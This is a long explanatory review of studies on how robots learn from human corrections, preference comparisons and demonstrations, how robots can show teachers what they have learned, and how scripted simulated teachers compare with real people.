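A person can show a robot what to do by guiding its arm, but the robot still has to infer which parts of the movement matter. In the usual form of kinesthetic teaching, the robot records the whole trajectory, including every hesitation and shake of the hand, and may copy these too.

The teacher can instead record keyframes, a few important poses that the robot connects. This leaves out the teacher's hesitations but also the speed of the movement, which matters when pouring coffee. The robot may also move over a laptop that the teacher would have avoided, unless she records a pose to one side of it.

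### Testing three assumptions about corrections

When a person corrects a robot during a task, she also decides when to step in. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested three assumptions that designers of correction methods commonly make:

- People step in only when the robot's motion has departed far enough from the task's goal.
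- People can tell whether the robot is going to fail, so they approve of any motion they leave alone.
- People trade precision against physical effort.

The model behind the update rule for pushes on a robot arm also weighs a better path against the effort of pushing.

The researchers recruited 60 people from a university community, with an average age of 27.5. Each supervised a Kinova Gen3 arm that put 64 shapes into holes of matching colours. Participants could move the arm by hand whenever they wanted. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn a bonus for each success. In fact, the robot followed a fixed plan and everyone received the full bonus.

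The robot's plan was right in 75% of trials for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half. The researchers also varied how easy it was to tell where the arm was going. Predictable motions took an efficient path, legible ones exaggerated the direction of the goal, and illegible ones first headed for the wrong holes. This made six groups of ten people. The analysis covers only the first correction in each trial.

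The researchers expected people to trust a good robot and wait longer before correcting it, but they report the opposite:

| Motion | Robot's planned success rate | Average time before correction | Share of path left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible | 75% | 13.6 s | 16.1% |
| Legible | 25% | 14.8 s | 4.4% |
| Predictable | 75% | 13.5 s | 14.2% |
| Predictable | 25% | 14.3 s | 4.6% |

They also used the robot's motion so far to estimate how far its apparent goal was from the right one. People stepped in at a smaller error with the good robot. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and are more lenient with a poor one. If so, the threshold for stepping in isn't fixed, and a method that assumes it is would misinterpret corrections unless it accounted for how the robot had done so far. However, the evidence is weaker than the small p-values imply, because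 the analysis treated about 1,950 corrections from 60 people as independent.

### Do people foresee failures?

Wang and colleagues report that people failed to correct 11.3% of the poor robot's failures but 2.8% of the good robot's (p < 0.0001). People also corrected 9.8% of the good robot's planned successes, compared with 2.0% of the poor robot's (p = 0.017). Both results contradicted the researchers' predictions.

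However, these numbers don't fit the paper's figures for the share of uncorrected trials that were failures. The poor robot's plan was wrong in 48 trials and right in 16. If people missed 11.3% of the failures, they left about five failures and nearly 16 successes uncorrected, so about a quarter of the uncorrected trials were failures, but the paper reports 4.1%. For the good robot, the same calculation gives about 1%, but the paper reports 7.1%. Averaging the rates over participants can't explain gaps this large.

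The numbers do fit if the paper accidentally swapped these two measures, and roughly fit if it swapped the two robots. Either swap would mean people missed more of the good robot's failures, as the researchers originally predicted. Swapping the robots would also reverse the timing result. Only the raw data can settle this, so it is safer not to rely on the direction of these effects.

People missed some failures and interrupted some motions that would have succeeded. They missed more failures in the first half of the session than in the second (p = 0.0095). For a method that counts silence as approval, a missed failure is more harmful than an unnecessary correction, because the robot learns that the failed motion was good, while an unnecessary correction usually still ends at the right hole.

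The assumption about effort held up better. People who applied more total force during a correction tended to place the shape more precisely. The correlation was weak in every group, though, so designers shouldn't rely much on force to judge how precise a correction is. For the poor robot, the correlation was significantly weaker with legible motions than with predictable ones (p = 0.0075).

### What the timing of a correction reveals

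Two later papers analysed a larger set of corrections by 120 people. They credit the data to the 2025 study, although that study's preprint reports 60 participants. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) count 3,585 corrections in 7,435 trials. Most came very late. Wang and Fitzgerald's set, taken from the first 90% of the robot's path, contains 876 corrections, about a quarter of the total.

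Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald trained a neural network to predict when a person would step in, given the robot's motion and the person's goal. The robot can then infer the goal from when the person steps in. Suppose a person grabs the arm, and the position and direction of her pull make it 60% likely that she wants the red hole and 40% likely that she wants the blue one. If the network predicts a 30% chance of her stepping in at that moment when she wants red, and a 10% chance when she wants blue, Bayes' rule raises the probability of red to 82%.

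Combining the timing of a correction with the start of the pull gave better estimates of the goal than either one alone, except when the researchers included corrections from the last tenth of the path. People grabbed the arm so close to the goal in those corrections that the arm's position was enough to identify it. The timing also added nothing after the person let go, because people usually released the arm very near the right hole.

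The network predicted corrections from seven features of the robot's motion. It was less accurate when the researchers gave it only one, the efficiency of the path as measured by the noisily rational model, so people seem to react to several aspects of a motion. Removing the distance to the goal improved the predictions, so people may pay more attention to where the robot is heading than to how far it still has to go.

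Wang and Fitzgerald tried several ways of turning the 876 corrections into comparisons. They compared the person's path after she stepped in with the path the robot had planned, either as a whole or at 30 matched points. For the motion before she stepped in, they assumed either that each moment was worse than the one before it, or that the motion improved up to a peak and then got worse. They trained a neural network on each set of comparisons to score the robot's states, then tested how well the scores identified the person's goal and predicted the time left until she stepped in.

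| Comparisons | Error in the inferred goal | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| After: whole paths | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| After: matched points | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Before: steadily worse | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Before: peak, then worse | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

The goal error measures the difference between two probability distributions, and zero is a perfect match. These figures come from the tests the researchers used to choose their settings. A weighted sum of features did far worse than the neural network at inferring the goal, with an error of 1.57 even for matched points.

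If training makes the score fall steadily until the person steps in, the score can forecast the correction even if her opinion of the robot didn't fall steadily. The program also received the true goal when making forecasts, though a working robot would have to infer it. A model that kept separate scores for the motion before and after a correction did well on both tests, including for people whose corrections it had not seen in training. But Wang and Fitzgerald haven't yet used the scores to control a robot, so they don't know whether people would have to correct it less often.

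### Corrections that come too late

A late correction can teach a robot to recover from a mistake without teaching it to avoid the mistake. If someone takes the wheel just before a car hits a tree, the car learns to swerve away from trees but not to stay on the road. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) measured this effect with a simulated humanoid robot that learned by copying its supervisor's actions. They used a program as the supervisor so that they could control the delay. With equal amounts of data, the robot's average reward was 4,165 when the supervisor stepped in early, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long ones.

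Their remedy is to have the supervisor rate how late each takeover was, from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (a crash, or a takeover too late to prevent one). A program uses these ratings to compare stretches of driving and learns a cost function from the comparisons. If a supervisor stepped in at level 3 in one stretch and let another pass while ready to step in at level 1, the errors in the first must have added up to more than those in the second. If she stepped in at level 1 in the first and let the second pass while waiting for level 3, either could be worse, so the program does not rank them.

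Zhu and colleagues tested this with human supervisors in a driving simulator, where a run ended early if the car crashed or left the road. On a highway, 34% of runs ended early with their method, compared with 85% for a car that only copied the supervisor's actions. The rates were 24% and 36% at a roundabout, and 40% and 45% at an intersection, where the car completed the turn about as often with either method.

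An earlier method treats driving as good when nobody steps in, and all of its highway runs ended early. When supervisors were slow to step in, much of the driving it counted as good was already going wrong. The new method needed more than 2,200 takeovers on the highway, and the paper doesn't state how many people supervised.

Supervisors often stepped in late even though the experiment didn't require it, either because they didn't react in time or because they waited to see whether the car would recover. Zhu and colleagues also assume that people trust an improving robot more and so step in later, but the 2025 study reported the opposite. Their supervisors' delays were partly built into the experiment, so it can't show which is right.

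### What the studies leave out

In the 2025 study, people supervised the robot for about an hour on a single day. The number of failures they missed was still changing during that hour, so their habits after weeks with the same robot could be quite different. The robot also never learned from the participants, and a person who corrects the same mistake every day for a month might give up or start to correct it earlier.

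Participants had to be able to stand for up to an hour, which excludes many of those who would use an assistive arm. Someone with a tremor or weak hands may also correct a robot less precisely, or let a small mistake pass because pushing the robot takes too much effort. A method that treats a lack of correction as approval would then wrongly infer that she was satisfied with those mistakes.

The participants had nothing else to do, stood next to the robot, and believed that each success would earn them money. Zhu's supervisors reacted late even when watching the car was their only task. Someone who is cooking while a robot clears the table would probably look up less often, and might notice a mistake only when a plate breaks.

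## Robots that show their teachers what they have learned

Two robots may move in the same way even though they have learned different things. Suppose the owner of the coffee arm wants it to keep the mug away from her laptop. The laptop is open, so any low path has to go around the screen. An arm that has learned to stay low goes around it, and so does an arm that has learned to avoid the laptop. Either way, she is satisfied and stops teaching. The next day the laptop is closed, and the arm that only learned to stay low carries the coffee across the lid. When she pushes it up and away, it may infer that she has changed her mind about height.

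She stopped too early and then gave a misleading correction because she could see the arm's motion but not the reason for it. Learning alone doesn't remove this problem. In the 2017 study of physical corrections, people found the learning arm no more predictable than one that didn't learn.

### Questions that reveal what the robot knows

A robot that learns from comparisons shows people two motions at a time, and people draw conclusions about what it knows from the motions it chooses. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of an arm that puts away dishes. It is sure that it should stack them but unsure how high to carry them. To learn as much as possible about height, it may show a low route that ends at the stack and a high route that never comes down to it. Someone watching would reasonably think that the arm is also unsure about stacking.

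Their method therefore includes a model of what the person infers. It summarises the robot's learning as z, which holds two numbers for each feature: the average value over the motions the robot would choose under its current belief, and the standard deviation of that value. A question Q has the same two numbers, μ_Q and σ_Q, computed over the motions it shows. The model supposes that the person expects questions to resemble what the robot has learned:

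P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

Bayes' rule then gives b_H(z), the probability that she assigns to each possible z after the last few questions. The robot asks the question with the highest score:

score = information + λ b_H(z*)

Here z* is what the robot has really learned. The information is the expected drop in the robot's uncertainty about her weights, and λ sets how much it matters that she understands the robot.

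Suppose the arm is certain of a weight of −1 on the distance between the dishes and the stack. It thinks the weight on height is equally likely to be −4 (she wants the dishes low in case they slip) or +4 (she wants them to clear the glasses). It has three routes:

| Route | Distance from stack | Average height |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0.2 |
| High, then down to the stack | 0 | 0.8 |
| High throughout | 1 | 1.0 |

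The low route is best if the weight on height is −4, and the route that comes down is best if it is +4, so the arm would stack the dishes in either case. Its z* has an average and a deviation of 0 for distance from the stack, and an average of 0.5 and a deviation of 0.3 for height.

The next table gives scores for two questions, each comparing the low route with one of the others. To keep the arithmetic short, we use the exponential above in place of b_H(z*) and set λ to 1.

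| Low route compared with | Information (bits) | Match with z* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High throughout | 0.71 | 0.59 | 1.30 |
| High, then down to the stack | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.59 |

A robot that chose questions only for the information they yield would ask the first question. A robot that uses both terms asks the second, which yields a little less information but shows the teacher that the robot has learned the stacking preference and is still unsure about height.

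As the person answers more questions, the robot has less left to learn and the information term shrinks towards zero. The robot's questions then gradually shift to showing what it has learned. Habibian and colleagues prove this for a person whose preferences are fixed and who always answers consistently with them.

In simulations with 100 artificial users, when the robot chose questions only to gain information, users learned no more about what it had learned than they did from random questions. When it chose questions only to reveal its learning to the user, it learned no faster than with random ones. Choosing questions by the combined score worked well on both measures, but the artificial users interpreted questions with the same formula that the robot used to choose them.

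### What people concluded

To test whether real people behave as the model predicts, Habibian and colleagues showed 50 online participants sets of three questions from a robot arm that was unsure about one or two of three preferences. The participants correctly identified the preferences it was unsure about (p < 0.001). The robot chose these questions to be as revealing as possible, so the survey doesn't show how people interpret ordinary questions.

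Ten people then taught a real robot arm three tasks, answering eight questions per task with each of two methods. One method chose questions based only on information, and the other used the combined score. People found the combined method's questions easier to answer and more revealing. When the arm showed them what it had learned, they rated the two methods about equally (p = 0.233), though a study this small could miss a modest difference.

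A second study with ten other people tested how this extra understanding could help. In a sorting task, the researchers prevented the arm from learning which cup to pick up, however people answered its questions. After 12 questions chosen for information alone, participants were unsure whether the arm had learned any of the three preferences. With the combined method, they recognised that it had learned two but not the third. Because the arm could not learn the cup preference, the study could not test whether participants would have used this knowledge to teach it.

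In a stacking task, participants could stop teaching whenever they thought the arm was ready. It was usually ready after two to four questions. When questions were chosen for information alone, participants never became confident and answered all 12. The combined method did not teach the arm noticeably better, but participants stopped after about six questions.

### Choosing examples that explain a reward

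A robot that has finished learning can still be hard to predict. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) reversed the roles in inverse reinforcement learning, so that a person infers an automated car's reward function from clips of its driving. The car always drives according to its own reward weights, but it chooses which situations to show. A clip of it merging beside another car shows how it trades safety against speed, while a clip of it on an empty motorway reveals almost nothing, because cautious and aggressive cars drive the same way there.

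The program adds one situation at a time, picking the one it calculates will most raise the probability the viewer gives to the true weights. The result depends on how the program assumes the viewer learns. Suppose there are three candidate sets of weights, under which the car would merge with a gap of 20, 21 or 35 metres, and the clip shows 20. A perfect learner rules out the other two at once, and the program stops. A person can't tell 20 metres from 21, so she still has two candidates and needs another clip in which they differ visibly. In the study, the program that assumed perfect inference chose only one clip.

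Huang and colleagues built five models of an imperfect viewer. In some, the viewer rules out a candidate only if its best path differs enough from the one in the clip, while in others the viewer just considers it less likely. The difference could be in reward, in the car's position on the road, or in strategy, such as merging in front of the other car or behind it. The researchers tested these models and the perfect learner on 161 online participants. Each person watched clips chosen under one model, then tried to pick the car's path from four options in each of six new situations.

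The best of the five models measured position and ruled candidates out. Its viewers did significantly better than those who saw the clip chosen for a perfect learner (p = 0.025), but the test didn't correct for picking the best of five, and most of the other models hardly improved on the perfect learner. Its viewers also didn't do significantly better than those who saw eight randomly chosen situations (p = 0.23).

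The errors suggested that all the models had failed to consider whether the clips showed every strategy. People who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think that it always merged in front. They did worse on merging cases than people who had seen no merging at all. When the researchers added clips so that every strategy appeared at least once, the best model beat random situations, though only just (p = 0.049), while random clips that covered every strategy did not. A viewer's understanding therefore seems to depend on both the choice of clips and their coverage, but the evidence is thin.

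### Weights and words

The robot could instead tell people its reward function directly. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) distinguishes explanations that list features and their weights from those that show behaviour. Lists work well when the reward has a few features that people can interpret. Demonstrations are better when the features mean nothing to the user or the weights are hard to translate into actions.

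A person may not have enough attention to absorb a full list. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, study explanations that group similar situations and give each group a single reward. They measure an explanation's complexity by how many bits of information it keeps about the features, and its distortion by how badly it predicts the reward.

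Suppose a robot arm distinguishes eight equally common distances from the laptop, with rewards from 0 to 7. If its explanation gives one average reward for all eight, the mean squared error is 5.25. Splitting the distances into "near" and "far" takes one bit and cuts the error to 1.25. Four groups take two bits and cut it to 0.25, and a third bit removes the remaining error.

Sanneman and colleagues tested such explanations in two simulated tasks, moving across a grid and collecting coloured samples. In both tasks, an explanation's complexity was related to the workload people reported, and its distortion to how well they understood the features. Distortion was also related to how well people understood the robot's resulting behaviour, but only in the grid task. The colour task needed more complicated pictures, so a good summary can still fail if people find it hard to read.

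People may also not believe a robot's spoken explanations. In experiments by Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, 2017), a robot could tell its human partner what to do or explain why it was acting as it was. The commands worked best and kept people's trust, but many participants doubted that the explanations were true.

*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which short, focused explanations helped people find errors in a robot's policy more accurately than long ones did. In another study in the review, denser feedback made people more aware of the situation but also increased their mental workload.

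### Naming what is missing

Unlike those experiments, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) measured whether people taught the robot better afterwards. Its robot identifies neglected features by how much they vary between demonstrations. If the owner carried the mug past her laptop at very different distances, the demonstrations are equally consistent with her not caring about the laptop and with her concentrating on keeping the mug level.

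Some features naturally vary more than others, so the program first simulates many robots, some that try to control each feature and some that don't, to learn how much variation to expect in each case. The robot then names each neglected feature using a fixed template, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind. When it combines the old and new demonstrations, it takes into account which features the teacher attended to in each set.

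In a user study with a real Franka arm, people who were told which feature the robot was uncertain about gave more informative demonstrations than people who received no guidance and people who watched the robot carry out what it had learned. The robot's motion can look correct even when it hasn't learned a feature, as happened with the open laptop, but a sentence that names the laptop makes the gap clear. Merker and colleagues later added similar explanations to comparison questions.

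### Robots with no weights to show

This method needs named features, which a neural network policy lacks. One remedy is to show people a simpler version of the policy. The 2023 review describes work by Kenny and colleagues, who made a learned policy act as a combination of a few behaviours that people had defined, such as turning right or going straight. After watching short videos of these behaviours, people predicted more accurately what the robot would do.

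In a case study for the same review, Habibian and colleagues instead showed where the network was unsure. Twelve people taught an arm to assemble a chair by stopping it and moving it to the right place. The arm trained several copies of its network. Like Mehta and Losey's robot, it counted as unsure when the copies disagreed, here about where to move next.

Participants taught the arm with three kinds of feedback. In the first, they saw only its motion. In the second, a screen showed a sphere at each place the arm was about to reach, green if the arm was sure and red if it was unsure. In the third, an augmented reality headset drew markers on the real workspace, and an inflatable wristband squeezed when the arm was unsure.

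The displays improved people's teaching as well as making them feel better informed. With motion alone, people misjudged which chair leg the arm was reaching for in 35% of trials and so taught the wrong step. One person moved the arm to the rightmost leg when it had been reaching for the leftmost. Nobody misjudged the leg with either display. The arm also ended up significantly closer to the correct positions with both the screen (p < 0.05) and the headset with the wristband (p < 0.001).

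The headset and wristband gave the smallest errors, significantly smaller than the screen's, but participants liked the screen most, partly because the headset was heavy. In a study by Diehl and colleagues, also in the review, people spotted faulty robot motions equally well on a screen and in augmented reality, but preferred augmented reality because it felt more natural. In both studies, ratings alone would have been a poor guide to how the displays affected understanding.

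The spheres show where the arm will go and whether the copies of the network agree, but not why. If every copy had learned to stay low from the same demonstrations, all of them would steer the arm around the open laptop, and the spheres would be green. The owner would again stop teaching too early, this time with more confidence. The review finds that communicating what a robot has learned generally increases people's trust, but here the extra trust would be misplaced.

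Showing disagreement is also harder for the large vision-language-action models that drive many recent robots, because training several copies of one would be expensive. Some systems built on language models produce estimates that are easier to display. The shared-control program by Fu and colleagues, for example, stores its guesses about the user's goal as short phrases such as "open the oven", each with a weight. A screen could list these phrases unchanged, and the user could see at once if her own goal was missing. But the list would cover only the robot's guesses about what she wants to do, not how she wants it done.

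## Simulated teachers compared with real people

Training a robot from comparisons can take thousands of answers, so researchers often have a program, called a scripted teacher, answer instead of a person. It compares two clips by their total reward, using a reward function hidden from the learning method. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice for testing preference-based methods. How far the results apply to people depends on how people's answers differ from the program's.

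### What each kind of test can measure

With a scripted teacher, researchers know the right answer, so they can measure how much true reward the trained robot collects. They can also repeat the experiment as often as they like. But they wrote the rule that produces the answers. If they use the noisily rational formula both to generate and to interpret the answers, a good result shows that the algorithm works as designed, not that people follow the formula.

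Researchers can also recruit people and assign them a goal. In the 2017 study of physical corrections, participants saw the path that the arm was supposed to take, then pushed the arm to correct it. The researchers therefore still knew the right answer, but the corrections came from real people. This design tests whether people can convey a goal, but not whether the robot's actual user would have wanted that path.

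When people judge by their own wishes, researchers have no right answer to check the results against. The exoskeleton studies therefore relied on blind comparisons with other gaits, which show that people like the chosen gait but not that it is the best one possible. If a wearer contradicts herself, researchers can't easily tell whether she made a mistake, changed her mind or noticed something that the model leaves out.

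### Teachers with built-in flaws

Early tests with scripted teachers mostly used one that never made a mistake. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with a perfect teacher and five others that each have one flaw. Given two clips of H steps, a teacher works through these rules:

1. If both clips have a total reward below a threshold δ_skip, it skips the question.
2. If the two totals differ by less than δ_equal, it calls a tie.
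3. Otherwise it picks clip 1 with the probability that the noisily rational formula gives.
4. It then reverses its choice with probability ε.

In the third rule, each clip's total reward S includes a factor γ that makes early moments count for less:

S = Σ γ^(H−t) r(t)

r(t) is the true reward at step t. The perfect teacher has β = ∞, γ = 1 and all other parameters set to zero. The random teacher has β = 1, and the mistaken one has ε = 0.1. The short-sighted teacher has γ = 0.9, so in a clip of 50 steps the last seven steps get just over half of the weight, and the first step counts about 0.6% as much as the last.

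The other two teachers skip questions or call ties. Their thresholds are a tenth of the robot's current average reward per clip, so the thresholds rise as the robot improves. If that average is 15, the threshold is 1.5. The table shows how often each teacher would then pick the better clip in three pairs with different total rewards.

| Teacher | 20 against 10 | 20 against 19 | 1.0 against 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
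| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random | Over 99.9% | 73% | 62% |
| Mistaken | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Skips questions | 100% | 100% | Skipped |
| Calls ties | 100% | Tie | Tie |

The random teacher makes mistakes on closely matched pairs. The mistaken teacher is just as likely to get an obvious pair wrong as a close one, like a person who presses the wrong key.

### What changed with the teacher

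Lee and colleagues tested two methods, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs per condition. PrefPPO is a version of the 2017 training loop with a newer learning algorithm. PEBBLE did better in most of the environments, and the researchers describe no teacher with which PrefPPO did better overall. The choice of teacher affected performance more than the choice of method. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from correct answers, including ties and skipped questions, but often did poorly when the teacher could be wrong. Training on softened labels, 0.95 and 0.05 in place of 1 and 0, hardly helped.

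On the four-legged walking task, the simulated teachers that skipped questions or called ties were more useful than the perfect one. Ties probably helped because the reward model can learn from them that two clips are close, while the perfect teacher gives the same label whether the clips score 20 and 19 or 20 and 10.

The benchmark also compared ways of choosing questions. On the same four-legged robot, asking about pairs where the reward model was uncertain worked best, even though the teacher that calls ties judged more of these pairs to be equal. Simulated tests could overrate this way of choosing questions, because a program answers a close call as quickly as an easy one, while a person may need longer or guess. Christiano and colleagues also used only synthetic answers when they tested which parts of their 2017 method mattered, including how it picked questions.

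The six simulated teachers have the same underlying preferences and differ only in how they report them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a teacher with a single flaw may not match real behaviour, and suggest combining several flaws. They did not compare any of the teachers with people, so the settings, such as a 10% error rate, are guesses.

### The same methods with human answers

Christiano and colleagues found that human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the robot task. At the low end, 700 human answers would be worth about 350 synthetic ones. Human answers were clearly better on one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant. But each human result comes from a single run, while each synthetic result is an average of five.

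In the video games that they also tested, human answers often worked about as well as a set of synthetic answers 40% smaller. The researchers suggest this is because people make errors, contractors working on the same run disagree, and they answer at an uneven pace. The robot keeps learning between answers, so if many arrive at once, they all concern similar behaviour. One contractor's irregular schedule made a hopping robot's progress uneven.

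In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that the effect of replacing human labels with scripted ones depended on the method. Their own method trains a policy on comparisons without a reward model. They compared it with Preference Transformer, which learns a reward model, combined with one of two standard learning algorithms, IQL or CQL. With human labels on six sets of recorded walking and running, the average scores were 78.8 for the new method, 67.8 for the IQL version and 62.2 for the CQL version, on a scale where 100 is an expert policy. With scripted labels, the new method and the IQL version performed about as well as they had with human labels, but the CQL version scored significantly lower.

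The new method still came first, but a researcher with only the scripted results would have judged CQL a much worse choice than it was with human labels. It is odd that a teacher who never makes mistakes led to worse learning. An and colleagues don't explain why, but they conclude that human and scripted preferences are not interchangeable.

The instructions may account for part of the difference, because the people in these studies followed written rules. On the Ant task, contractors had to prefer the robot standing upright, and only then the one moving faster. Christiano and colleagues believe this is why the human answers worked better there. The true reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but the bonus was less useful for learning. For a running robot, An and colleagues did the labelling themselves. They preferred the robot that went farther and, if two were similar, the one that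 staggered less. The human and simulated teachers in these studies therefore followed different rules. A program that applied the written instructions could separate the effect of the rules from the effect of using people. If it led to the same results as the people did, the instructions would explain the gap.

### A small average gap

Luu and colleagues needed only ten labelled pairs of clips per task. Their program measures how similar clips are, using a neural network trained on videos of everyday human activity. It matches thousands of unlabelled clips to the labelled ones and transfers the preferences to them. They tested the method with labels from a scripted teacher and from people. Four people without a robotics background labelled clips for the arm tasks, and the human labels for the walking and hopping robots came from an earlier study.

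Their results are below, next to the scores of a robot trained on the same recordings with a reward of zero everywhere. Such a robot mostly copies the recorded motion.

| Recordings | Scripted teacher | People | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 105.7 | 109.3 | 53.6 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 66.3 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 108.1 | 90.8 | 100.7 |
| Open a door | 84.0 | 85.6 | 59.6 |
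| Open a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| Slide a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
| Sweep into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 | 46.6 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 | 54.2 |

The gap between the first two averages is only 3.1 points, and more than three quarters of it comes from one set of recordings, Walker medium-expert. Without the two Walker sets, the average for human labels is slightly higher, at 75.6 against 75.2.

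On Walker medium-expert, the reward learned from people did worse than no reward at all. Half of the recordings in that set come from an expert, so copying them already scores about 100. Good labels can therefore add little, but poor ones can still do harm. This kind of failure is hard to see in an average over the seven sets.

The table also leaves out a set of hopping recordings on which scripted labels did not work for any of the methods tested, even when many were used. Luu and colleagues used human labels there instead and scored 91.1, compared with 87.5 for training on the true reward. Leaving this case out probably makes the scripted teacher look better than it is.

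### When people disagree with the benchmark

In tests on walking robots, researchers often use the same reward function to generate the simulated teacher's answers and to score the result. Cao and colleagues did this in their main tests of residual reward models. A person judging the same clips may care about things the reward function doesn't measure.

Suppose the reward is one point per metre walked, minus half a point per unit of effort. In one clip the robot staggers for 3.0 metres and uses 1 unit of effort, so it scores 2.5. In the other it walks steadily for 2.8 metres and uses 2 units, so it scores 1.8. The scripted teacher picks the first clip. A person may pick the second, because the distances look alike and the steady walk looks better.

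The benchmark counts her answer as an error. If she keeps choosing steady walks and the robot learns from her, its score will fall, and the researcher can't tell from the score whether the method failed or learned what she wanted. The test is flawed because its reward is only an engineer's estimate of good walking. Researchers collect comparisons from people because such an estimate may not capture what people want.

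Some disagreements between simulated teachers and real people come from what people can't see in a video, such as the robot's effort. If a person chose a steady walk and the simulated teacher didn't, researchers could show her the effort as a number and ask again. If she still chose the steady walk, her choice would reflect a preference rather than an oversight.

A reward function may measure success accurately and still be hard to learn from. In the 2017 experiments, robots trained on 1,400 synthetic answers did slightly better than robots trained directly on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues think the learned reward gave credit earlier, for behaviour that usually leads to high reward. So when robots trained on human labels score higher on the true reward than robots trained on it directly, the cause may be better guidance during training rather than better judgement of the goal.

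### Choosing methods in simulation

The main argument for scripted teachers is that they save time. Lee and colleagues allowed PEBBLE up to 20,000 answers per run on the arm tasks. At the three to five seconds per answer that contractors needed in 2017, a person would need roughly 170 to 280 hours to answer for ten runs of one method on one task. A program answers instantly, and other laboratories can rerun the experiment exactly. Researchers can also change one flaw in a scripted teacher at a time, which is how Lee and colleagues could show that wrong answers did more damage than ties.

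Screening methods with a perfect simulated teacher can rule out some that would learn from a person. With the omitted hopping recordings, scripted labels failed and human labels worked.

Tests with simulated teachers probably overstate a method's benefits more often than they understate them. Researchers who choose a method and tune its settings with a scripted teacher tend to end up with whatever suits that teacher. Combining signals, for example, helped QuickLAP and the pizza-making robot much less with real people than with simulated ones, which behaved more like the robots' models of people.

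### A sounder test

Researchers could start by giving the same pairs of clips to people and to the scripted teacher and reporting how often they agree. They could also use people's answers to set the scripted teacher's error rates instead of guessing them. If people contradict the reward on 5% of obvious pairs and 40% of close ones, a scripted teacher with those rates is a better stand-in than one that errs on 10% of all pairs. Researchers could then tune the method with this teacher and fix the method's settings before testing it with people.

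The people who give the labels should not have designed the method, and each should teach a separate robot. Luu and colleagues report the spread over five training runs, which shows how much training varies, but not how much the result depends on who gave the labels. The Walker recordings show why the comparison should also include a robot trained with a reward of zero.

None of this shows whether people want the result. To find out, people have to choose, by their own wishes, between the new method's motion and a competing method's without knowing which is which. These tests need more people than many robot studies include. If ten people each make one choice, at least nine must pick the same method for chance to be an unlikely explanation (p = 0.02). With 20 people, 15 are enough (p = 0.04).
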